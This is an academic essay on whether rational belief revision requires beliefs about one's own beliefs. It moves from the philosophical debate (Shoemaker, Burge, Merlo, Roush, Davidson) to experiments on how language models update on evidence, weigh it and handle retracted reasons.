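- Anyone with normal human rationality revises their attitudes in response to new experience, in ways that make them more consistent and coherent.
- Removing an inconsistency in a rational way requires knowing what one's attitudes are.
- So nobody with normal human rationality is self-blind.

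Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Suppose you believe that Anna is at work, and that her car is in the car park whenever she's at work. Then you look and see that her car isn't there. These three propositions can't all be true, but that alone doesn't call for a change in your beliefs, since you don't believe every proposition in most inconsistent sets. Shoemaker argued that to see that this set does call for a change, you must be aware that you believe all three propositions, or at least that you have some reason to believe them.

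Fricke replies that this confuses what makes something a problem with what you have to notice to spot it. A figure is a circle only if all its points are the same distance from the centre, but you can recognise a circle by comparing it with another one, without knowing anything about distances. Likewise, the trio is a problem for you only if you believe all of it, but you can spot the problem by noticing that there are good reasons for each proposition, all of them about Anna and her car, and that the three propositions can't all be true.

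Shoemaker also argued that someone with no idea what he believed would, on noticing the inconsistency, have to conclude that the facts themselves were inconsistent. Fricke answers with the example of a dog that hears its food bag rustle, expects food and gets none. The dog surely doesn't decide that reality contradicts itself, and it doesn't need to know what it expected. People often revise their beliefs in the same way. If I think the key is in the drawer, open the drawer and see no key, I stop believing that it's there. I may then infer that I used to have a false belief, but I can change my mind about the key without doing so.

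All this suggests that revision could be automatic. Shoemaker accepted that some of it is, but he replied that to resolve an inconsistency we sometimes have to investigate, by deliberately collecting data or running an experiment. For example, a chemist who gets two conflicting results might run a third test. On Shoemaker's view, her decision makes sense only in light of second-order beliefs, because she is trying to repair her own set of beliefs.

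This is the best part of his case, but it isn't conclusive. The chemist could choose the third test because it would give different results for the two substances that might be in the flask, which is a fact about the substances. Her uncertainty might lead her to run it even if she has no belief that she is uncertain. Fricke agrees that scientists do rely on second-order knowledge of their aims and theories, but doubts that every investigation requires it. In any case, much of this knowledge is recorded in notebooks and publications. A chemist who looks up what she concluded last month learns about her own beliefs the same way any colleague could.

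Shoemaker also argued that without self-knowledge, deliberation would just be a conflict among a person's beliefs, and the person would have no part in making up their own mind. Fricke is less sure that this picture is wrong, because although we can choose what to pay attention to, the insight that changes our mind usually just comes to us, much as we see what is in front of us.

### Could George fake it?

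Shoemaker's main argument against self-blindness doesn't depend on revision. He imagined a self-blind man called George. Since George is rational, he will see that it's absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it" (Moore's paradox). He'll also realise that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?" If he is careful, nothing he says or does will reveal that he is self-blind. Shoemaker concluded that it makes no sense to call him self-blind.

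Byrne and Paul look for a case in which George would go wrong. His cat comes in soaking wet and the forecast was for rain, so he concludes that it's raining. But he also notices that he is leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. If he saw someone else do that, he would conclude that they didn't believe it was raining. So his evidence seems to support "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", the sentence he is supposed to avoid. Shoemaker answered that George has overlooked part of his evidence about himself, namely that he has evidence of rain. Byrne and Paul object that having evidence involves believing it. To take account of the evidence he has, George would need to know that he believes the cat came in wet, which is the kind of knowledge he is supposed to lack.

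They also ask why we shouldn't say that George has just learned to fake self-knowledge. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues to tell what to call "red" and "green", and do it so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Amy Kind makes a related objection in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003), arguing that Shoemaker treats knowing one's own mind as the same thing as knowing it by introspection. George might know his own mind, but from the same evidence other people use to know it. Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* (2021), argues that the paradox doesn't even show that a rational person can't be wrong about what they believe.

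If these critics are right, George's perfect performance does not prove that he has self-knowledge. Two people might revise their beliefs in the same way, one by consulting what she believes and the other by thinking about the things the beliefs concern, such as rain and cats.

Shoemaker later proposed a closer tie between the two orders of belief. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), he argued that believing something and believing that one believes it are constitutively related, meaning that the connection is part of the nature of these states. When a belief is "available", meaning that the person is ready to assent to it, reason from it and act on it, the person also believes that they have it. According to the MIT handout, the first-order belief is then part of the second-order one, along with rationality and a grasp of the relevant concepts, and nobody can falsely believe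 that they believe something.

On that view, anyone rational who understands what beliefs are has a second-order belief about each of their available beliefs. But this doesn't meet the earlier working standard for second-order representation, which requires a state that is distinct from the first-order belief and can be wrong about it. So even if Shoemaker's view is correct, it gives no reason to expect such a state. One can also accept his claim about self-blindness without accepting the constitutive view. *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* argues that even if self-blindness is impossible, the best explanation treats beliefs and beliefs about them as wholly distinct states.

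### Burge on critical reasoning

Tyler Burge connects self-knowledge to a particular way of reasoning. Suppose you find a hole in a bag of rice and what look like droppings on the shelf, and conclude that there's a mouse in the house. You have reasoned, but only about the house. If you then ask whether a hole and some droppings are enough to justify your belief in a mouse, you are doing what Burge calls critical reasoning, in which one treats one's reasons as reasons and checks them. *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality*, which supplies the mouse, quotes his argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

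- We are critical reasoners: we sometimes review our beliefs and our reasons for them, and we change the beliefs accordingly.
- To review them we must make judgements about what we believe and why.
- If those judgements weren't normally true, or we had no right to rely on them, reviewing our beliefs couldn't make them any more rational.
- So we are entitled to rely on our judgements about our own beliefs.

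A thinker is entitled to these judgements because of the part they play in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains that the thinker doesn't need to give a philosophical argument to have this entitlement.

David Owens doubts that such judgements contribute much to changing one's mind. If you can already see that the droppings are evidence of a mouse, the further judgement that you ought to be moved by them seems to add nothing, and he calls it "an idle wheel". The objection is strongest when a review merely confirms what you already thought. A review that turns up a mistake can change your mind, but you could find many mistakes without thinking about your beliefs at all. For instance, you might discover that the droppings are actually caraway seeds.

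*Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality* adds a regress argument. If our ordinary beliefs are rational only because second-order judgements supervise them, something must explain why those judgements are rational. A third layer of judgement would need supervising too, and so on. If second-order judgements can be rational without supervision, then presumably ordinary beliefs, such as beliefs about mice, can be too. Hilary Kornblith has raised similar worries about philosophers' reliance on reflection. *Don't Think Twice* (Kornblith 2019) argues that common sense overrates reflective belief and almost certainly misdescribes how people think. Many animals solve problems in ways we can't explain without crediting them with beliefs and desires.

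The regress is a serious problem for the claim that all rational belief depends on supervision. It is less of a problem for Burge, who can allow that plenty of rational thinking is uncritical. But that makes his argument hard to use as a test, because his conclusion applies to people who are reviewing their own beliefs, and we couldn't know that someone is doing this without already knowing that they have beliefs about their beliefs.

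### Evidence that looks misleading

The philosopher Giovanni Merlo approaches the question through a paradox. Mary believes that John is in Paris, but he calls to tell her he is in Madrid. Evidence is misleading if it supports something false, so as long as Mary believes that John is in Paris, she should regard the call as misleading. But someone who regards evidence as misleading doesn't seem able to see why it should count. So it seems that Mary can't rationally change her mind, and neither can anyone else.

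The argument depends on a demanding view of rational revision, in which Mary's new belief must fit the evidence and she must reach it by appreciating that evidence. She has to grasp that John is telling her he's in Madrid, that this is a sign that he is, and that it should therefore bear on the question of where he is. If she merely guessed correctly, she would meet only the first requirement.

One might reply that the call makes it irrational for her to keep believing that John is in Paris, so she drops that belief, and with it the idea that the call is misleading. She can then appreciate what John said. Merlo objects that if she appreciates the evidence only after changing her mind, her appreciation can't be what changed it. But while she still believes that John is in Paris, she seems unable to appreciate the evidence, because she takes the call to be misleading.

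Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about knowledge. If I know something, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, so I can apparently ignore all such evidence from now on. A common answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge, so by the time I get the evidence, I may no longer know the thing. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio points out that this doesn't help when the new evidence is weak. I may still know, but it would be dogmatic to give the evidence no weight. Merlo makes the same point about belief. Even when Mary ought to go on thinking that John is in Paris, she shouldn't treat evidence against it as irrelevant. So she must be able to appreciate evidence while still regarding it as misleading.

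Merlo suggests that she can do this if she is aware of her belief as a belief. She can then reason that if John were in Madrid, it would still seem to her that he was in Paris, because she believes he is, and what we believe seems true to us even when it's false. So it would be risky to dismiss the call merely because John is in Paris. Seeing that risk gives her a reason to count the call as evidence, although she hasn't yet changed her mind. According to Merlo, knowing in general that people have false beliefs wouldn't be enough, since she has to apply the thought to herself.

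Merlo presents this as a sketch and admits that other solutions may exist and that the notion of risk needs more work. Seeing a risk has to mean thinking that if she were wrong, she couldn't tell. It can't mean thinking that she might be wrong, because on his view somebody who believes something has stopped treating its falsehood as a live possibility. But if she has ruled out being wrong, one may wonder why the thought that she couldn't tell should move her.

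She may also have a simpler way to see that the call matters. John would very likely say he was in Madrid if he were there, and very likely wouldn't if he were in Paris. Both thoughts are about John, and together they explain why the call is relevant.

### What conditioning on evidence takes

We can make this more exact with credences. Suppose Mary starts with a credence of 0.9 that John is in Paris and 0.1 that he is in Madrid. She thinks there is a 95% chance he would say "Madrid" if he were there, and a 2% chance that he would say it from Paris, as a joke. The standard rule for revising credences, called conditionalization, is to adopt as her new credence the one she previously had on the supposition that the evidence was true. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in Madrid after the call should be

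$$P(\text{Madrid}\mid\text{call})=\frac{0.95\times 0.1}{0.95\times 0.1+0.02\times 0.9}\approx 0.84.$$

Mary revises her credences using the evidence and her old credences. She has to have those old credences, but she doesn't need any beliefs about them. As Roush (2016) says in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, a person can show that she appreciates how one claim supports another by revising her credence accordingly, without any beliefs about the support or about her own beliefs.

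This also handles weak evidence. Suppose the only sign that John is in Madrid is a remark from an acquaintance, who would say so with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.4 if it weren't. Mary's credence that John is in Paris should fall from 0.9 to about 0.86. She gives the remark some weight but still thinks the acquaintance is probably wrong.

Merlo could answer that this changes the subject, because his paradox is about outright belief, which he thinks settles a question even when it falls short of certainty. He may also want appreciation to come before the revision and explain it, whereas Roush thinks revising can itself show appreciation. They differ mainly on whether rational revision needs that separate step. Anyone who thinks it does still has to explain why thoughts about John wouldn't be enough.

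Roush mainly aims to rebut another argument for self-knowledge, which is based on betting. Many philosophers hold that if your credences are rational, nobody can offer you a set of bets that you consider fair but that would lose you money whatever happens. They have argued that you are exposed to such a loss if you are wrong or unsure about your own credences.

Suppose Anna's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7, but she is only 60% sure that her credence is 0.7. She then considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if her credence in rain is 0.7. A bookmaker buys this ticket from her for 60p, and she has to pay out £1. She loses 40p, and given her actual credence, she was bound to lose it.

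Roush asks us to compare this with a bet on a coin that has already landed heads under a cup. If Anna is 60% sure of heads and sells the same sort of ticket on it, she is also bound to lose 40p, given how the coin landed. But we wouldn't call her irrational, because she just doesn't know how it landed. A sure loss has to be a loss in every relevant possibility. The coin could have landed tails, and Anna's credence in rain could also have been different. The argument can exclude those possibilities only by assuming that she must know her own credence, which is what it was meant to prove.

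A second betting argument starts from a principle called Self-Respect. On the supposition that your credence in some claim $q$ is $x$, it requires your credence in $q$ to be $x$:

$$P(q\mid P(q)=x)=x.$$

If you follow this rule and are certain what your credence is, you must be right about it. The argument is that anyone who breaks the rule is open to a sure loss. Roush replies that another rule protects you just as well:

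$$P(q\mid P(q)=x)=P(q).$$

Under this rule, Anna's credence in rain stays at 0.7 even if she supposes that her credence is really 0.5, because what she thinks is not evidence about the weather. The rule applies only if she has no relevant information about how reliable her credences are. Roush argues that a person who follows it can be badly wrong about her own beliefs without being exposed to a sure loss.

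These mistakes aren't far-fetched if a belief is a disposition to act, as Roush holds, following Frank Ramsey. In experiments where CVs differed only in the racial associations of the names, people who sincerely deny having any racist beliefs have still favoured some job applicants over others. On Roush's view, they are wrong about what they believe. Someone who thinks beliefs must be accessible to consciousness would describe these cases differently.

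Roush's betting cases show that the probability axioms alone don't entail a requirement of self-knowledge. This result concerns rationality only in the sense of coherent credences. Shoemaker and Burge have a richer notion of rationality, and the cases don't show that a person could do everything Shoemaker and Burge call reasoning while ignorant of her own beliefs.

### Davidson on surprise

Donald Davidson made an even stronger claim, that you can't have beliefs without the concept of belief. He thought only creatures with language could have that concept, and concluded that only they have beliefs. He supported his claim partly with the example of surprise. If I open the drawer and am surprised to find no key, he would say, I must have noticed that my belief was false, and I couldn't notice this without the concept of belief.

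Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that Davidson's argument fails however we understand "the concept of belief". Suppose it means the ability to see that other people can have false beliefs, which psychologists test with experiments like the Smarties task. On the usual interpretation of these experiments, children can't do this until they are about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it's hard to deny that they have beliefs, so Davidson would be wrong that having beliefs requires the concept. Some newer experiments suggest that babies understand false belief before they can talk, in which case he would be wrong that the concept depends on language.

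Perhaps he meant something less demanding, a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. His appeal to surprise suggests this reading. But babies who can't talk also seem surprised. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched as she put one toy behind a screen and then another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes results like this to show that a creature without language can be surprised by a mismatch between the world and its picture of the world. Roskies also rejects the argument on an intermediate reading, on which the concept is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The premises can all be true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

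Roskies disputes the link with language, but Davidson's step from surprise to the concept of belief matters more for the question about revision. Roskies finds that step plausible if surprise involves recognising that one's belief was false, but surprise needn't involve that. A baby might expect two toys, see one and look longer because of the mismatch, without thinking of its expectation as something it had. This explanation fits the infants' looking times equally well. If surprise can be about toys rather than beliefs, then revising a belief after a surprise doesn't show that a creature has a second-order belief.

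### When the evidence is about the believer

The case for second-order belief is weakest for the most ordinary revisions, in which someone changes a belief about the world in response to evidence about the world. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish unreflective from reflective responsiveness to reasons and argue that the unreflective kind isn't confined to humans. Mary's change of mind about John could be unreflective. She may well have thought about her own belief, but the change doesn't show that she did.

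Things are less clear when the evidence is about the person who has the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who has confidently identified somebody seen close up. The witness then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress at the time. This is higher-order evidence. It gives no new information about what the culprit looked like, and it would be just as relevant if the witness had picked out someone else. To make use of it, the witness apparently has to connect a general finding about eyewitnesses with their own identification and how sure they are of it. (Roush has a rule for how far one's confidence should then change.)

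That is a much better candidate for a revision that requires a second-order belief, but it still doesn't require privileged access. A detective who read the witness's statement could apply the same research to it and trust the identification less. The witness could do the same by reading the statement as if it were somebody else's.

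## What does it show when models revise on ordinary evidence?

Mary could change her mind about where John was by thinking only about John. Most tests of belief revision in language models are like her case, because the evidence is about something like a coin or a gene rather than the model itself. These tests can't show that a model has second-order beliefs, but we need them as a baseline. A model that drops a correct answer when a user asks whether it's sure may have represented that answer as uncertain. But if it also drops correct answers about museums whenever it reads any news about museums, we don't need second-order beliefs to explain its reaction to the user.

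### Two standards of rational revision

Bayes's rule, which gave Mary a credence of about 0.84 that John was in Madrid, is easier to use here in terms of odds. Before the call, her odds on Madrid were 1 to 9. John was 47.5 times as likely to say "Madrid" if he was there as if he was in Paris (0.95 divided by 0.02). The rule tells her to multiply the two:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{call}\mid\text{Madrid})}{P(\text{call}\mid\text{Paris})}=\frac{1}{9}\times 47.5\approx 5.3.$$

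Odds of 5.3 to 1 amount to a credence of 0.84. Statisticians call the multiplier, here 47.5, the Bayes factor. It doesn't depend on how likely Mary thought Madrid was beforehand, so researchers can use it to judge the size of a revision separately from its starting point. Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, the order in which she receives two pieces of evidence shouldn't matter.

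The other standard is for beliefs that one either has or lacks. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their model and its offshoots still form the core of the field. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and lays down rules, or postulates, for how the set may change when a new sentence comes in. Suppose Tom believes that the museum is open on Mondays, that entry is free and that his train home leaves at six. Six of the rules can then be put roughly as follows:

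- Success: if Tom revises on the news that the museum closes on Mondays, he ends up believing that it closes on Mondays.
- Consistency: he doesn't also go on believing that it's open on Mondays.
- Inclusion: he gains only what follows from the news and his old beliefs. If he hears that the museum has a café, he doesn't also come to believe that the café is expensive.
- Vacuity: if the news contradicts nothing he believes, he gives nothing up. The café is no reason to stop believing that entry is free.
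- Extensionality: logically equivalent news has the same effect. "It closes on Mondays and Tuesdays" should change his beliefs exactly as "It closes on Tuesdays and Mondays" does.
- Preservation: unrelated beliefs stay as they were. The news about Mondays has no bearing on his train.

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that these rules describe ideally rational revision, so real life may offer counterexamples. If a known prankster told Tom that the museum was closed, he could reasonably ignore Success and go anyway. Now suppose Tom believes that every city museum closes on Mondays and that this is a city museum, and then finds it open on a Monday. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but the rules don't specify which. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) reports that philosophers have proposed many ways of choosing,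 such as giving up whatever explains least, but haven't settled on one.

Like Bayes's rule, the postulates don't require beliefs about beliefs. When Tom accepts the news, it becomes true that he believes the museum closes on Mondays. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* explains that the AGM model doesn't represent that kind of change. The model revises only first-order beliefs, so a system could satisfy every postulate without having beliefs about its own beliefs.

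### Leaving the right things alone

*AGM-Bench*, a benchmark from 2026, tests language models against the six postulates and further rules for successive revisions, using 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven models usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically broke Inclusion and Preservation. Over a series of revisions, they often kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over a series. Both came out in early 2025, so current models may well do better.

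Success is the easiest of these rules for a language model, since it can pass by repeating the latest statement in its context. To satisfy Preservation, it has to work out what the statement doesn't affect. Researchers therefore need to score the two separately. *Belief Revision* (2024) did this with models up to GPT-4 Turbo, reporting one accuracy for cases where new information should change the conclusion and another for cases where it shouldn't. A model that always changed its conclusion would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

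The seven models in *AGM-Bench* gave up unchallenged beliefs as well as challenged ones. We should therefore be careful with tests in which a model abandons an answer under challenge, because the model may be revising too much rather than judging the answer unreliable.

### Updates that are too large

Real evidence is rarely as clear-cut as one sentence contradicting another. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published results in biology. A typical hypothesis is that a drug makes a certain gene more active in a certain line of cancer cells. The model reads up to sixteen results from other experiments, such as what the same drug did in different cells, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a real experiment whose result the model doesn't see. The full set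 contains 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology, half of them true.

To follow a model's revisions, the researchers gave it separate prompts with no results, one result, two results and so on, without showing it the probabilities it had given before. A revision in this experiment is therefore the difference between two fresh judgements, one of which uses an extra result. It involves neither a memory of an earlier belief nor a belief about that belief.

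The researchers queried Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. Both gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were generally too low. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared distance between the probability and the truth, were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The poor scores are partly excusable, because only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data show a significant effect, so a model with some knowledge of biology has good reason to start low.

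The revisions are more informative, because one can judge them separately from the starting point. Igoe and colleagues measure each revision in decibans, a logarithmic scale for Bayes factors. A rise of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten, and a move from 50% to 60% is about 1.8 decibans. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. To check the size of the revisions, the researchers looked at how much more often hypotheses turned out true after large upward revisions than after tiny ones from similar starting points. They summarised this comparison as a slope, where 1 means that the revisions were the right size and 0.5 means that they were twice as large as the outcomes justified.

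Every model had a slope below 1. The worst was the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, at 0.13, so its revisions were about eight times too large. The best, at 0.89, was a version of the same model that the researchers had trained on the task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came in between. The method somewhat exaggerates the problem for models that write out their probabilities, because each probability is a single random sample and some of the apparent revision is noise. But *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* also found overreaction. When the older Llama-3.1-70B estimated its opponent's cards in poker, its revisions were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

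Igoe and colleagues brought the slope to 0.89 by rewarding the model according to how close its stated probability came to the outcome of the experiment. The reward didn't depend on the model's assessment of itself. A model can evidently learn to revise by nearly the right amount from feedback about genes and drugs alone, so revisions of the right size wouldn't be evidence of second-order belief either.

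### First and last

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the order of the evidence matters. They took one compelling result and placed it first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list whose other nine entries were neutral and always in the same order. They then compared the model's belief when the result came first with its average belief when it came later:

| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Shift from a belief of 50% |
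|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning | +0.69 | up about 4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning | +0.20 | up about 1 point |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | none detectable |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | down about 1.5 points |

Order effects are small or absent in the two newest models. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, was in a trained version of Qwen3 that outputs a number directly instead of writing it. That version also had the best Brier score in the study, so a model can be good at forecasting and still be sensitive to order.

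A related test paired a supporting result with a constructed opposing result of equal size. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the effects each result has alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.26 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.55, but Qwen3 was off by 7.54 without reasoning and 2.87 with it.

Order effects matter for second-order tests because a challenge always comes after the answer it challenges. A model that gives slightly more weight to whatever it reads last will look unsure of itself, and one that favours what it read first will look stubborn, even if the model has no view about its own answer. The effects in the newest models are too small to explain a complete reversal, but a shift of a point or two could change the answer to a close question.

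### Two identical predictions

Some beliefs are harder to shift than others that look exactly the same. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, study this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. Someone who starts out treating every possible chance as equally likely, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, should predict heads on the next toss with probability

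$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One head in two tosses gives a prediction of 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. After one more head, the first rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Li and colleagues say the two beliefs have the same content (the current prediction) but different weight (how many new observations that prediction is worth). People also have trouble with this distinction. Their confidence depends more on how lopsided the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

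To measure weight, the researchers first give a model some evidence about the coin, then add $m$ new tosses, usually sixteen, and see how the prediction responds. They repeat this with different proportions of heads in the old evidence ($\pi$) and in the new tosses ($\kappa$), and fit the equation

$$p_{\text{post}}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

Here $p_{\text{post}}$ is the prediction after the new tosses and $c$ is a constant. The number $a$ measures how much the old evidence still counts, and $S$ how much the new tosses count. Their ratio, multiplied by the number of new tosses, is the weight $w$. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the formula for $p$ gives

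$$p_{\text{post}}=\frac{1+64\pi+16\kappa}{82},$$

so $a$ is 64/82, $S$ is 16/82, and the weight is exactly 64. If a model had an $a$ of 0.5 and an $S$ of 0.35 instead, its 64 old tosses would be worth only about 23 new ones. Using a ratio has the advantage that a model which squeezes all its probabilities towards the middle still gets the right weight, because the squeezing shrinks $a$ and $S$ equally.

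The researchers presented the same evidence in two main forms. A record lists the tosses one by one ("H T H H…"), and a summary gives the totals, such as 37 heads and 27 tails. An ideal reasoner would make the same prediction from either. The researchers also asked for the prediction in two ways that should give matching answers, as the number of heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and as the probability that the next toss lands heads.

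The nine models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, through Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, to Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. (The number gives the size in billions of parameters.) When they answered without reasoning first, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. Here is how much 64 tosses were worth in four of the models:

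| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The models gave every record too little weight, so they overreacted to the new tosses, as they did with biology. With summaries, they erred in both directions.

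The researchers also compared records and summaries more directly, without using the equation. They picked records and summaries of 64 tosses after which a model gave nearly the same probability for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose prediction moved about as far in both cases.

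The layout of the tosses also affected how much Llama-3.1-8B revised its prediction, although a line break is hardly evidence about a coin. When the sixteen new tosses started a fresh line, the model's prediction for the next outcome followed them with a slope of 0.36, more than the ideal 0.20. When the same tosses continued the old line, the slope was zero.

### Reading the evidence again

Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out each prediction from the text in their context, without keeping a running count of the evidence. The weight of a belief then depends on what the model picks up from the text each time. A summary makes the proportion easy to read, so a model may use it and overlook the number of tosses it is based on.

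Several experiments support this account. In one, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 tosses and then hid the first 48 from everything after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, so any running count would have survived in their activations. But the weight fell from about 14 to about 4, and the record's influence on the current prediction fell by a similar proportion, as one would expect if the model needed to look back at the tosses themselves.

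They also tried to add beliefs directly. By altering the activations of the two 8B models, they could produce the same prediction that a record would have produced. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of this effect, while a passage about a town library left it in place. The text contained no evidence for the added prediction, so the models had nothing to reread. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the added prediction lasted about as well as a natural one, possibly because most of that model's layers carry information forward in a running state. This explanation may therefore not fit every model design.

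Another attempt bears more closely on second-order belief. The researchers took the average difference in activations between long and short records and added it to a short one. If that difference had encoded something like "plenty of evidence", the belief based on the short record should have become harder to overturn, but it didn't in either of the two models they tested. They tried only this simple difference and copying activations from the end of a long record, so they may have missed a more complicated code. But so far nobody has found a state in these models that sets how firmly they hold the coin belief.

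Most of the problem disappears when models reason before they answer. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote out the number of heads and tails, added the new tosses and answered from the total. They then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they had started from a record or a summary. The answers also followed the written count when the count was wrong. For example, Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Of the 183 Qwen3.8-27B traces in which a miscount made a difference, 179 gave the answer that followed from the miscount.

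The researchers ran a similar test on three proprietary models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 valued both records and summaries at close to 64. GPT-6 Sol gave records roughly their proper weight, 67 to 72, but valued summaries at only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always reasoned briefly first, because users can't switch its reasoning off. Gemini 4 Argon mostly didn't, so it may have learned to do the counting without writing it down, but outsiders can't inspect either model to find out.

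### A firm belief and a belief about firmness

A belief with a weight of 64 is one that moves little when sixteen new tosses arrive. A model can have such a belief without representing how firmly it holds it, so the weight is not itself a second-order belief. To believe that it holds its prediction firmly, a model would need a further state that could be mistaken, for instance one that represented the prediction as hard to shift when sixteen tosses would in fact shift it a long way.

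We could look for such a mismatch by asking a model in advance how far a run of new tosses would move its estimate. Li and colleagues leave open whether models can predict their own revisions better than an observer who sees only the text. Some of the models they tested would suit this experiment because they revise so differently from an ideal reasoner. When Qwen3.5-397B has a summary of 64 tosses and gets 16 more, raising the share of heads among the new tosses from 50% to 75% should raise its estimate by about 5 percentage points, but it raises the estimate by about 10. If the model predicted 5, it would be describing good reasoning about coins rather than its own behavior. A prediction of 10 would be more interesting, although the model could still arrive at it by imagining the tosses and giving its usual answer.

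If the re-reading account is right, the smaller models probably don't carry a lasting sense of how firmly they hold the coin belief. They might still form one while reading. But a state that registers "there were 64 tosses" is about the coin's history, and anyone who reads the same text can form it, so it would give the model no privileged access to its own beliefs.

The account also means that the same answer doesn't guarantee the same state. If a model revises more readily when its earlier answer is presented as its own than when it is presented as advice from another model, the cause may be the different layout of the two prompts. A researcher would have to rule that out before concluding that the model has an opinion about itself.

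### When the reason goes away

Responding to withdrawn evidence seems to require more knowledge of one's own reasons than responding to new evidence does. Suppose I think a shop is open because you told me so, and you then say you were thinking of another shop. To respond properly, I apparently need to know that I believed it because you told me. But if I also saw the lights on, I should still believe the shop is open.

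*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests models on both kinds of case. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. In other versions somebody else has the highest score, and the answer should change.

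The ten open-weight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. They all got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they answered correctly 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5% and left the first almost unchanged. Park and colleagues found a similar gap on two sets of logic problems, but not on a set about tracking events. On that set, models answering without reasoning did slightly worse when the answer should change.

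In many of the errors, the model seems to reject B simply because the user withdrew a statement about B. In some of the written reasoning, the models excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. Telling them to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay the same by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four sets of problems. Training on the task itself worked much better, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy on these cases from 17.1% to 99.8% in the candidate task. But the improvement carried over only slightly to the other sets, so the models may have learned the task rather than a general habit of checking the remaining evidence.

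The researchers also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. On the logic problems, the models reported less need when the answer should stay the same, even though they got those cases wrong more often, so their reports were a poor guide to when another look would have helped.

A model could drop a belief when the reason for it is withdrawn without representing why it held that belief. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, do store reasons. If one has stored "choose B, because B has priority" and the priority is withdrawn, it can detect that the choice has lost that support, but it still has to check whether anything else supports B. A model could instead ignore its first answer and work out the question from the remaining evidence. It would then be right whether the answer should change or stay the same, without representing anything about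 its earlier thinking. Park and colleagues make the related point that neither repeating nor rejecting a first answer shows that a model has reassessed the evidence.

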